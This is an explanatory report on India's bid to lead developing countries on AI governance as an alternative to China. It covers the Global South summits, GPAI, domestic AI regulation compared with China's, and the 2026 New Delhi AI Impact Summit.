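# India's bid to lead the Global South on AI governance as an alternative to China

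## What has India done to speak for the Global South on AI?

Since 2023 India's government has presented itself as the voice of developing countries on artificial intelligence (AI). It has gathered them at online summits, promoted its digital systems through the G20 (a forum of the world's largest economies), chaired an international partnership on AI and hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. China also seeks these countries' support. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body for AI in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which India had not joined by September.

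India and China both claim to belong to the Global South, a loose political grouping of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. They compete there over AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, voluntary commitments and international bodies that shape how people build and use AI. They also compete over technology. India mainly offers digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, such as Aadhaar, its national identity system, and UPI, its real-time payment system. The technology on offer also includes open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own computers without relying on the maker's servers.

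China's model combines state control of AI at home with an offer abroad of technology, training and intergovernmental bodies built on national sovereignty. In February 2026, an Indian policy professional arguing for India's approach on the website of NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, conceded that China's model gives countries scale and speed, but said it also brings deep strategic dependence, opaque governance and less freedom to set policy on data. Beijing presents its offer as respect for each state's right to govern itself.

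As a working test, a country is a rival pole if others copy its rules, join its institutions or rely on its technology as an alternative to China's. This depends on what other governments do, so India's speeches and summit attendance figures are not enough to show that it qualifies.

### The Voice of the Global South summits

On 12 and 13 January 2023, a few weeks after taking over the G20 presidency, India convened the first Voice of Global South Summit, ten online sessions for leaders and ministers. The High Commission of India in Accra's *Summary of Deliberations* (2023) gives the number of participating countries as 125, but its appended list contains only 124 because Sri Lanka appears twice. India defined the South broadly enough to include Serbia, Albania and Belarus, but China, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia are not on the list. Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered to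 share India's experience with vaccines, biometric identification and digital governance, and announced five initiatives, including scholarships and a science and technology programme, but the summary does not mention AI.

The second summit was held on 17 November 2023, again online. New India Samachar (2024), a government magazine, puts the number of participating countries at 125, while the Embassy of India in Cairo's *The 3rd Voice of Global South Summit 2024* (2024) gives only "over 100" for each of the first two summits. Leaders affirmed the "crucial role" of DPI and called for fairer access to the digital economy, according to the Embassy of India in Cairo's *Chair's summary* (2023), which again does not mention AI. India did announce a later meeting on AI and the Global South, according to Gateway House (2023), a Mumbai think tank. New Delhi hosted its next AI meeting four weeks later,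 but it was for a partnership that few developing countries belonged to.

The third summit, on 17 August 2024, drew 123 countries and 21 heads of state or government by the official count. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar confirmed afterwards that India had not invited China or Pakistan, according to The Tribune's *123 countries joined Voice of Global South Summit* (2024). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *Chair's Summary* (2024) mentions AI once, reporting that IT ministers discussed how DPI and "responsible and accessible" AI tools could improve public services and raise production. Modi proposed a Global Development Compact with technology sharing as one of its four elements. He announced $2.5 million for trade promotion and $1 million for training in trade policy, but nothing specifically for AI.

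These texts are India's own accounts of what participants said. Deccan Herald's *Is India emerging as the voice of Global South*, by a fellow at Gateway House, reports that the organisers of the third summit did not intend to produce an agreed document or a set of deliverables. The same fellow's *Voicing again, the Global South Summit* (Gateway House, 2024) says such meetings must become more than "tick-box events" and need achievable milestones. No fourth summit seems to have followed. *India and the Global South* (2026), by the former ambassador Sajjanhar, counts three, the last in 2024, and India's Ministry of External Affairs still listed only those three on its website in May 2026.

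### The G20 presidency

The January 2023 summit was meant to collect developing countries' priorities for India's G20 year. At the New Delhi summit of 9 and 10 September 2023, the G20 admitted the African Union as a permanent member, and participants at the November meeting credited India with the change. The African Union's seat is probably the most durable thing India obtained for other developing countries in this period. India's Foreign Secretary, Vinay Kwatra, also claimed that more than half of the G20 leaders' declaration dealt with priorities of the Global South, but this is his own tally, from the Embassy of India in Cairo's *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary* (2023).

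At the same briefing, Kwatra pitched DPI by saying that India had built and paid for its digital systems itself and would happily share them without creating debt. A reporter asked whether participants had raised China's role in developing countries' debts. Kwatra replied that nobody had named individual countries, but that "everybody knows what kind of credit causes debt".

India used its G20 presidency to promote DPI internationally. Mishra (2025), in *Responsible AI & Global Governance*, listed the results: a G20 framework for DPI systems, an online repository describing 54 systems from 16 countries, a $25 million Social Impact Fund, and the One Future Alliance, an India-based body to give governments technical help. Mishra, a management consultant, strongly supports the policy, but the results look more modest on inspection. Two years after the G20 summit, he still described the alliance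 as "proposed". Divided among the 125 countries India counted in January 2023, the fund would come to $200,000 each. The repository comes closer to meeting the rival-pole test because it allows a government to copy a system without buying it, although listing a system does not show that any government has copied it.

### What GPAI was and what India wanted from it

India's most formal role in AI governance came through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that India and fourteen other members founded in June 2020. By the time India led it, GPAI's *Community* page listed 28 countries and the European Union. China never joined. Members had to endorse principles covering human rights, democratic values and trustworthy AI, which were written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

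GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) created no legally binding rights or obligations for members, and directed the group to concentrate on applied projects "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Expert groups produced reports, datasets and tools, with support centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. Three governments shared the chair at any time, each serving one year as Incoming Chair, one as Lead Chair and one as Outgoing Chair. The Lead Chair ran the council's meetings, normally hosted the annual summit and spoke for the group under its members' guidance. If a member objected to a proposal, passing it required a two-thirds majority. The chair's power was therefore limited to the agenda, the guest list and a seat on a steering committee that reserved one of its six government places for an emerging or developing country.

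India won the chair of the Global Partnership on AI with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, followed by Canada and the United States, according to Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI* (2022). The government page, Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, links the candidacy to India's standing as one of the largest economies of the Global South and lists India as Incoming Chair in 2023, Lead Chair in 2024 and Outgoing Chair in 2025. As Lead Chair, India aimed to bring more countries of the Global South into the discussion, pool expertise and resources, and spread the knowledge and use of AI, according to a forum post, Research Data Alliance's *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023*.

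Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported that by mid-2024 India's ambition had grown. India hoped to make GPAI the leading authority on AI and expand it to 44 countries, then to 65 by the following February. The expansion was partly meant to dilute the influence of European Union members. The headline used the phrase "global AI regulator", but GPAI's terms of reference did not allow it to be one.

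### The 2023 GPAI declaration

GPAI's ministers adopted a declaration in New Delhi on 13 December 2023. All 29 members backed it, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). India hosted the meeting as Incoming Chair, and the ministers thanked Japan for leading the group that year.

The seventh paragraph of GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) comes closest to India's aims. In it, ministers supported India's intention to promote projects on "equitable access to critical resources" for AI research, and named computing power, good and varied datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. In the next paragraph, they backed the development of skills, infrastructure and risk management, "including among low and middle-income countries". They also made sustainable agriculture a new theme for GPAI's work and committed to seeking more diverse members,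 particularly among poorer countries.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's minister of state for IT, told reporters that the declaration sought to make AI and its benefits available to all countries, "including the Global South". The term "Global South" does not appear in the text, and the promise is narrower than he suggested. The paragraph on computing and data concerns partnership "among GPAI Members", and most developing countries were not members. The ministers set no budget or deadline and gave nobody a right to computing time. India did get rich governments to acknowledge in writing that unequal access to computing and data is a problem for AI governance. That acknowledgement was useful to a country seeking to speak for the Global South, but it gave other governments no rule to copy.

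### The merger with the OECD

While India was preparing to lead GPAI, the OECD was hosting the group's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. A concept note from GPAI (2024) records that members failed to negotiate a replacement, extended the agreement by six months and set up a working group to find a permanent solution. In March 2024, the working group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint body with the OECD under GPAI's name. Members chose the joint body.

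Ministers announced it in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, when India was Lead Chair. Less than seven months earlier, they had reaffirmed GPAI's "independent and unique identity" in the same city.

India gained from the bargain. In its July declaration, GPAI (2024) put all members on an equal footing, whether or not they belonged to the OECD. This gave India, Brazil and Senegal the same formal say in the merged programme as France or the United States. The combined group started with 44 countries, the number India had first aimed for, and OECD (2024) stated that it aimed to admit developing and emerging economies too.

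But admission became harder. Previously a two-thirds majority could admit a country, but the new partnership decides by consensus, so a single member can keep an applicant out. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, an applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show a record of promoting responsible AI grounded in human rights, have experts to nominate and pay €20,000 a year. The fee would hardly deter a government, but the demand for experts might deter a small country with few AI specialists. A political test that rich democracies wrote might also deter applicants.

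The table counts the Global South countries on the membership lists. Which countries belong to the Global South is a matter of judgement, so it separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones.

| GPAI membership | Countries | Clearly Global South | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under India's chair, before the merger | 28 | 5 (Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico, Senegal) | Singapore, Türkiye |
| July 2024, after the merger | 44 | 8 (the same five, with Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica) | Singapore, Türkiye |
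| February 2026 | 46 | 8 (no change) | Singapore, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia |

The share of clear cases was 18 per cent both before and after the merger. Thirteen of the sixteen countries that came in with the OECD were European. Two countries have joined since, Malta and Saudi Arabia, both in February 2026. India had hoped to have 65 members a year earlier.

### Paris and the "third way"

India next co-chaired the AI Action Summit with France in Paris in February 2025. This was the third in a series of government summits on AI, after meetings hosted by Britain and South Korea. Modi announced there that India would host a successor. *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025), a notice from the Embassy of India in São Tomé, billed it as the first global AI summit in the Global South.

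By then Indian writers were calling the country's offer a "third way". The NDTV article makes the fullest case for it. It argues that governments become dependent on a handful of private firms if they use American technology, or on a foreign state if they use Chinese technology. India offers designs that a country can replicate, adapt and run for itself, along with light-touch regulation that a poorer state can afford. The article compares this to non-alignment, the refusal of many newly independent countries to join either side in the Cold War, and cites DPI cooperation agreements with more than twenty countries. Mishra also argues that India can speak for the 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that by his count have no part in the main AI governance initiatives.

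Two directors of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi urged India, in *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (Hindustan Times, 2026), to stand for strategic autonomy and seek access to rare earths without aligning with a dominant bloc. They also warned against treating the Global South as a monolith, and asked India to bring gig workers, local languages and vulnerable communities into the discussion. They wrote more cautiously than others of a "third way", which they saw as an opportunity that India had yet to turn into an agreed position.

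The twenty-odd agreements are the best evidence for the argument because they concern the technology other countries use. But countries can sign an agreement to cooperate without having a working system, and a payments network is not AI, though AI services may one day run on it.

India's claim to represent the South is weaker. Its only elected office in AI governance was as head of GPAI, a group of mostly rich democracies. GPAI's founding principles came from the OECD, and its support centres were all in G7 countries. Apart from India, only two of its 28 countries, Senegal and Serbia, had attended India's first Voice of Global South Summit. Other candidates to represent the South, including China, Brazil and South Africa, had not attended either.

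Indian officials reasonably reply that somebody has to open these groups from the inside. Kwatra concluded from the African Union's admission to the G20 that existing groups can become more inclusive if a member presses them. That has not worked so far in GPAI, where Senegal was the only African member when India took the chair and still was in mid-2026.

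## How does India regulate and build AI at home, and how does that differ from China?

Neither India nor China built its AI rules around a general AI law. India relies on existing laws and voluntary measures, although its government began to argue in 2026 that AI needs its own law. China's internet regulator has issued binding rules for one technology after another since 2022, and companies must register public chatbots with it.

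### From "AI for All" to the 2025 guidelines

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, published a national AI strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All". It dealt more with using AI than with controlling it. Its five priority sectors were healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and smart mobility, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS. NITI Aayog added seven principles for responsible AI in 2021, but these did not bind companies. In *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, Sharma and Ramann (2023) still found that India had "yet to take a stance on AI governance". They thought India could offer developing countries an alternative to the American, European and Chinese approaches, but only after defining its own approach.

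The government first tried to control AI models on 1 March 2024, when the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) advised online platforms to obtain "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable models to Indian users. On 15 March it issued a new advisory without that requirement, presumably because of industry concerns, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. India therefore never had a licensing system for AI in the strict sense. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the reversal as a sign of agility, but it also meant that companies had to guess for two weeks whether their models needed permission.

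MeitY appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 and released its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November. The committee adapted seven principles from a central bank report on AI in finance:

- trust
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- "understandable by design"
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The third is the most distinctive. Other things being equal, the committee wanted responsible innovation to take priority over caution.

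The committee did not propose a separate AI law "at this stage", partly because existing laws cover many harms. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfake impersonation, and data protection law covers the use of personal data to train models. Regulators in fields such as finance can also supervise AI in their own sectors. The committee reasoned that heavy compliance duties might slow AI adoption, which it expected to bring growth and jobs. It also saw voluntary measures as quick to change and a source of evidence for binding rules later. Its long-term plan, though, included drafting new laws as risks emerged.

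The committee also found gaps in the laws it proposed to rely on. The Information Technology Act, passed in 2000, defines an "intermediary" broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but does not make clear how the term applies to systems that generate text. The act's immunity for content supplied by others probably does not protect many generative AI systems. The committee also wanted a review of India's law against prenatal sex selection, because AI could reveal a foetus's sex from a medical scan.

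The committee proposed a group to coordinate AI policy across ministries and an expert committee to advise it. It assigned technical research and safety testing to the existing AI Safety Institute. MeitY created the group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*, and the expert committee soon afterwards. The group's tasks include sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". But IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the group excludes the central bank and the competition, telecoms, securities and data protection regulators. This is odd because the government had defended the guidelines by saying that sector regulators would enforce the law (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

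### Where India is not light-touch

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 binds companies that process personal data, including AI developers. It generally requires consent or another lawful ground, and allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees. The act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which limits its reach over AI training. It also lets the central government exempt state agencies. The government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties.

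The rules on synthetic media took effect much faster. MeitY issued them on 10 February 2026 and they applied from 20 February, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. They cover artificially created or altered audio and images that look real. Companies offering tools to make such material must:

- use technical measures to block unlawful output, such as child abuse material, false documents and deceptive portrayals of real people
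- label permitted material prominently
- embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool's provider

Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask people whether their uploads are synthetic, and check the answers. India's rules on removing online content are strict. All intermediaries must act on a government or court removal order within three hours, down from 36, which leaves them almost no time to contest the order.

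### The government changes its mind

In December 2025 the government told parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. By July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, was saying "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He thought existing law had coped with early problems such as deepfakes, but that new threats might require more.

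On 8 October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now justified a law, but he set out no draft obligations, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The ministry missed the deadline and in early December blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

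The change may be smaller than it sounds. Vaishnaw also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Still, a government that copied the 2025 guidelines now would be adopting a policy that India is reconsidering.

### China's binding rules

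China's rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online censorship. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require influential services to file details of their algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) took effect in January 2023.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They make providers responsible for what their systems produce and require output to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, separate measures have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

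The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research models or in-house company tools that the public cannot use. China therefore concentrates its controls on systems that could influence public opinion and leaves much industrial AI to other laws.

### Releasing a chatbot in each country

The table sets out the main duties, at the end of 2026, of a company that wants to offer the public a free, text-only chatbot using a model it trained itself. The Chinese test figures come from a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024.

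| Stage | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Before release: approval | None | Pass a security assessment and register the service with the internet regulator |
| Before release: training data | Comply with data protection law as its duties take effect | Use lawful sources and check at least 4,000 samples by hand, with at least 96% acceptable |
| Before release: testing | Voluntary | Prepare at least 2,000 test questions; at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable |
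| After release: users | No general identity check | Verify users' real identities |
| After release: labels | The 2026 labelling rules do not cover text | Label generated text |
| After release: unlawful output | Obey legal orders, within three hours if the company counts as an intermediary | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the regulator |

In India the company can launch its chatbot whenever it likes. The guidelines encourage it to publish a transparency report and provide a way to complain, but it faces no penalty for ignoring this advice. Its main difficulty is legal uncertainty after launch. If the chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, the company cannot be sure whether Indian law will treat it as an intermediary carrying other people's content or as the source of the statement. If the company adds realistic images or voices, the 2026 rules apply and India's requirements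 become more like China's.

A company in China knows much more about what officials expect than one in India, but it must satisfy them before launching, which can take months. The tests cover discrimination, privacy and political content such as incitement to subvert state power. Companies that build on a model already on the register go through a simpler process. The system slows companies down but has not closed the market, since the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

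### The technology India could share

India's best-developed export is digital public infrastructure (DPI). The Modular Open Source Identity Platform, which a university institute in Bengaluru developed using lessons from India's own identity system, Aadhaar, is free software that governments can run themselves. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used it for their national identity systems. India's payment system, UPI, has spread less deeply. Shops in countries such as France, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates accept it, but mainly from Indian visitors. In 2024, the central banks of Namibia and Peru signed agreements with the international arm of India's payments corporation to develop similar systems for their own citizens.

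The guidelines argue that digital public infrastructure could also make AI cheaper to deploy in developing countries, because a new service could use existing systems to identify people, exchange data and make payments.

India is also trying to build legal requirements into software, which officials call a "techno-legal" approach. Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system first used in finance that shares personal data only with digital proof of consent. In October 2026, MeitY launched a handbook on adapting it for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Another government could copy the design. But the guidelines committee warned that such privacy tools can reduce a model's performance and do little to control how the model is used after training.

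The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion), according to *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025). The mission subsidises access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models. Its pool had reached 38,231 GPUs by August 2025. The latest official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), still gave the figure as "over 38,000" in February 2026, against a target of 100,000. The mission's public library of datasets grew faster, from 1,500 to more than 9,500.

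China has far more computing power than India. Its industry ministry put national capacity for AI at 788 exaflops in mid-2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If every GPU in India's public pool matched an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, the pool would provide about 38 exaflops, or 5 per cent of the Chinese figure. This rough comparison overstates China's lead because it compares a whole country's capacity with that of one public scheme.

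Chips do not explain the whole gap between Indian and Chinese models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 GPUs for the main training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. India's pool of GPUs is almost 19 times as large, though many users share it and DeepSeek needed other chips for its experiments. Suri argued in early 2025 that India had concentrated on hardware and neglected talent, data and research. Nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, and only about a fifth stayed in 2022. Even Sarvam AI, a well-funded Indian startup, had to train on synthetic data because it could not find enough good Indian material.

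Sarvam has since released two language models, trained on subsidised GPUs, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them (Mittal, 2026, *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*). The larger has 105 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. Size is only a loose guide to quality, but Chinese companies have also released many of the strongest open-weight models. India's advantage is in its own languages, which could help neighbours who speak Bengali, Tamil or Nepali but offers less to a ministry working in Swahili or Hausa.

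The Indian government has preferred open-source technology for decades, to cut costs and avoid dependence on suppliers. This preference extends, with limits, to Chinese work. India restricted DeepSeek's Chinese-hosted services because they store data in China, but Mittal reports that policymakers privately treat DeepSeek's published model as a technical blueprint. India is therefore drawing partly on Chinese research as it tries to offer an alternative to Chinese AI.

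### Does India's approach suit poorer countries?

The guidelines committee believed that India's "balanced approach" could benefit the Global South. The case for it is mainly practical. A government can adopt a set of principles and ask its existing regulators to apply them, without paying for a new agency. It can also revise its approach easily if the technology changes. China's system needs officials who can assess each company's training data and test results, and many small states would struggle to find such people.

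However, the Indian approach relies on existing law. India has had an information technology act for a quarter of a century, along with established regulators for banking, securities and telecoms. Sharma and Ramann warned that many developing countries lack strong data protection and AI policies, which makes misuse easier. In these countries, light-touch regulation could mean very little regulation. They may also lack India's bargaining power. About a billion people in India are online, according to Hairsine (2026), in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, so a global platform has good reason to meet a three-hour deadline there, but it might ignore one set by a country of two million people.

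Weak enforcement is a problem in India too. The Press Information Bureau's 2026 summary concedes that voluntary frameworks have no legal force, that liability among developers, deployers and users is unclear, and that people harmed by AI often have no effective way to complain.

DPI still leaves a country dependent on private companies. Two apps with American owners, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handled about four-fifths of UPI payments in 2025. Public control of the underlying system gives India power over the rules and prices, which it would not have over a wholly private network. But foreign firms may still control most customer accounts in a country that adopts the Indian design.

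Two developing countries, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, passed general AI laws in late 2025 that owe more to Europe than to India or China. Both laws regulate systems according to their risk, the central idea of the European Union's AI Act. These two cases suggest that a country looking for a complete statute will find more to borrow from the EU, though India or China may have more influence elsewhere, and governments rarely credit the laws they draw on. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) recommends that India also adopt the EU's risk-based design, build on its own digital public infrastructure and hold the state to the same standard as business.

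## What did the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi achieve?

The AI Impact Summit gave India its largest audience and longest list of supporters so far. Ninety countries eventually endorsed the summit's declaration, but it commits them to almost nothing. India's more specific charter on sharing AI resources attracted far fewer supporters, and most of the money that companies pledged was for India itself.

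### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Britain and South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired, gave more attention to sustainability and access. India went further in that direction in New Delhi and concentrated on using AI in farming, health, education and public services.

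The table compares the main declarations. The counts of references to AI safety come from *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
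| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes |

About 600,000 people attended the New Delhi summit, which opened on 16 February. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and 22 heads of state or government came, including the leaders of Brazil, France, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic also attended.

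Few Chinese participants came to the summit, though China endorsed its declaration. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that one attendee called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", and attributes this to the overlap with Chinese New Year. The holiday fell on 17 February, so the explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out a political reason as well.

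### What the endorsers agreed to

Officials had settled the declaration's wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which went to member states' delegations on 10 February, contains a draft that differs from the final text only in minor corrections. The final version, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven pillars, which India called "chakras". Each pillar refers to at least one voluntary instrument.

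| Pillar | Instrument | Purpose | What endorsers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation | Took note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Help countries copy and expand successful uses of AI | Took note of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | Collect testing tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognised its development |
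| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect researchers and pool their capabilities | Took note of it |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform | Exchange lessons on using AI for social inclusion | Took note of its development |
| Human capital | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | Prepare workers for an economy that uses AI | Took note of them |
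| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Reduce AI's demands on energy and resources | Recognised that the principles "would guide us"; took note of the playbook |

In UN practice, "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so a government that took note of the Charter acknowledged that it existed without joining it or promising to follow it. "Would guide us" is stronger because it refers to the endorsers' own conduct, but it applies to principles with "voluntary" in their title. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of fewer than 1,000 words.

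If Kenya, which endorsed the declaration, wanted computing time for its universities, it could point out that 90 governments had recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable. But it could not claim computing time from any of them, because the declaration contains no budget, deadline or procedure for requests. The endorsers also did not create a body to check progress. Their main promises about their own future conduct were to "foster shared understanding" and to keep working towards "shared aspirations".

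The declaration does not mention the Global South or developing countries by name. It also omits digital public infrastructure (DPI), India's main offer to other countries, and refers only to "robust digital infrastructure" as a requirement for using AI.

The text almost entirely omits risks from advanced AI. The endorsers agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but did not say which aspects they meant. The text does not cover loss of human control over AI, the use of AI in cyberattacks or biological weapons, or testing before release. At Bletchley Park, governments and companies had agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before deployment.

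A summit session examined how developing countries could influence AI safety standards, according to Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. The working group on safe and trusted AI had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a name that appears in the programme on *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras. In the declaration, the corresponding platform became the "Trusted AI Commons".

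### Who endorsed it

The published totals of endorsers differ mainly because countries kept joining. On 21 February, the government broadcaster News On AIR reported 88 endorsers in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, broke this down into 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD).

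An early list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries because it adds Bangladesh. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest official list also includes Colombia, bringing the total to 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. One of the Carnegie India essays counts the two organisations twice by giving the number of countries as 92 and then adding the organisations.

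Of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration, 38, or 42 per cent, clearly belong to the Global South if China and India both count. Singapore, three Gulf monarchies and four Central Asian states are doubtful cases, and including them raises the share to 51 per cent. All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. India had drawn a much larger group of developing countries to its own online summits.

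South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Argentina, Vietnam, Malaysia and Ghana are missing from the latest official list of endorsers. Pakistan's poor relations with India are an obvious explanation for its absence, but the reasons for the others are less clear. Nigeria endorsed the Bletchley declaration, so it does not object to such texts in principle. A missing endorsement may be due to slow paperwork as easily as to disagreement.

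The list of signatories is not evidence of an Indian camp, because it includes both the United States and China, and countries could sign without choosing between them or preferring India to either. The declaration refers to "respecting national sovereignty", which China could welcome, and to "industry-led voluntary measures", which suited the United States. At the summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised global oversight and urged countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology, a policy his government could keep while endorsing India's declaration.

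The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a better guide than the declaration to support for India's agenda, because governments had to endorse it separately. Singh and colleagues counted 25 countries and international organisations that had endorsed it by the end of April, little more than a quarter of the number behind the declaration. The Charter is also voluntary, so fear of legal obligations does not easily explain the gap.

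### Where the money was going

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over the next two years, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The largest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance ($110 billion over seven years) and Adani ($100 billion by 2035). Together these exceed $200 billion but run well beyond two years, so Vaishnaw's timetable looks optimistic. *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (Outlook Business, 2026) gives different totals of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for deep technology.

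Some of the money had been committed before the summit. Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to India in 2025. At the summit it said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, the largest sum announced there for developing countries in general. Nolan describes this as building on the Indian commitment, so a substantial part may go to India.

South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) records that Guterres used the summit to call for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries AI skills, data and affordable computing power. This was 1.5 per cent of the investment Vaishnaw expected in India, yet the summit's declaration does not mention the fund. The main pledges at the summit included no Indian public money for AI in other developing countries. India did well at attracting investment, but this gave poorer governments little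 reason to rely on it as an AI supplier.

The data centres will also put pressure on India's water supplies. One of the Carnegie India essays estimates that their annual water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and most of them are in cities short of water. India supports the summit's principles on resource-efficient AI, but the essay finds no binding sustainability requirements for data centres.

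### What has happened to the platforms

The Global AI Impact Commons is an online library of AI projects already in use. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the project's results, its partners, and the staff, technology and money it needed. One describes Adalat AI as a tool for Indian courts that could also suit African countries with similar common-law systems. Pilots have begun there. Adalat AI is a good example of what India wants to share, but the pilots do not show that any African court found the tool through the library.

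Singh and colleagues warned in April that the library still needed a permanent institution and stable funding. Someone has to verify new entries and update old ones, or the library will become unreliable. They also suggested including failed projects, which would help a ministry decide what to avoid.

The science network began with 19 partner countries, according to The Arunachal Times, an Indian newspaper. India also launched a Resilient AI Challenge with UNESCO and France. The inclusion working group proposed an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which is probably the platform that the declaration mentions without naming. By early December 2026, none of the declaration's platforms seems to have published its budget, staff numbers or the number of governments using it.

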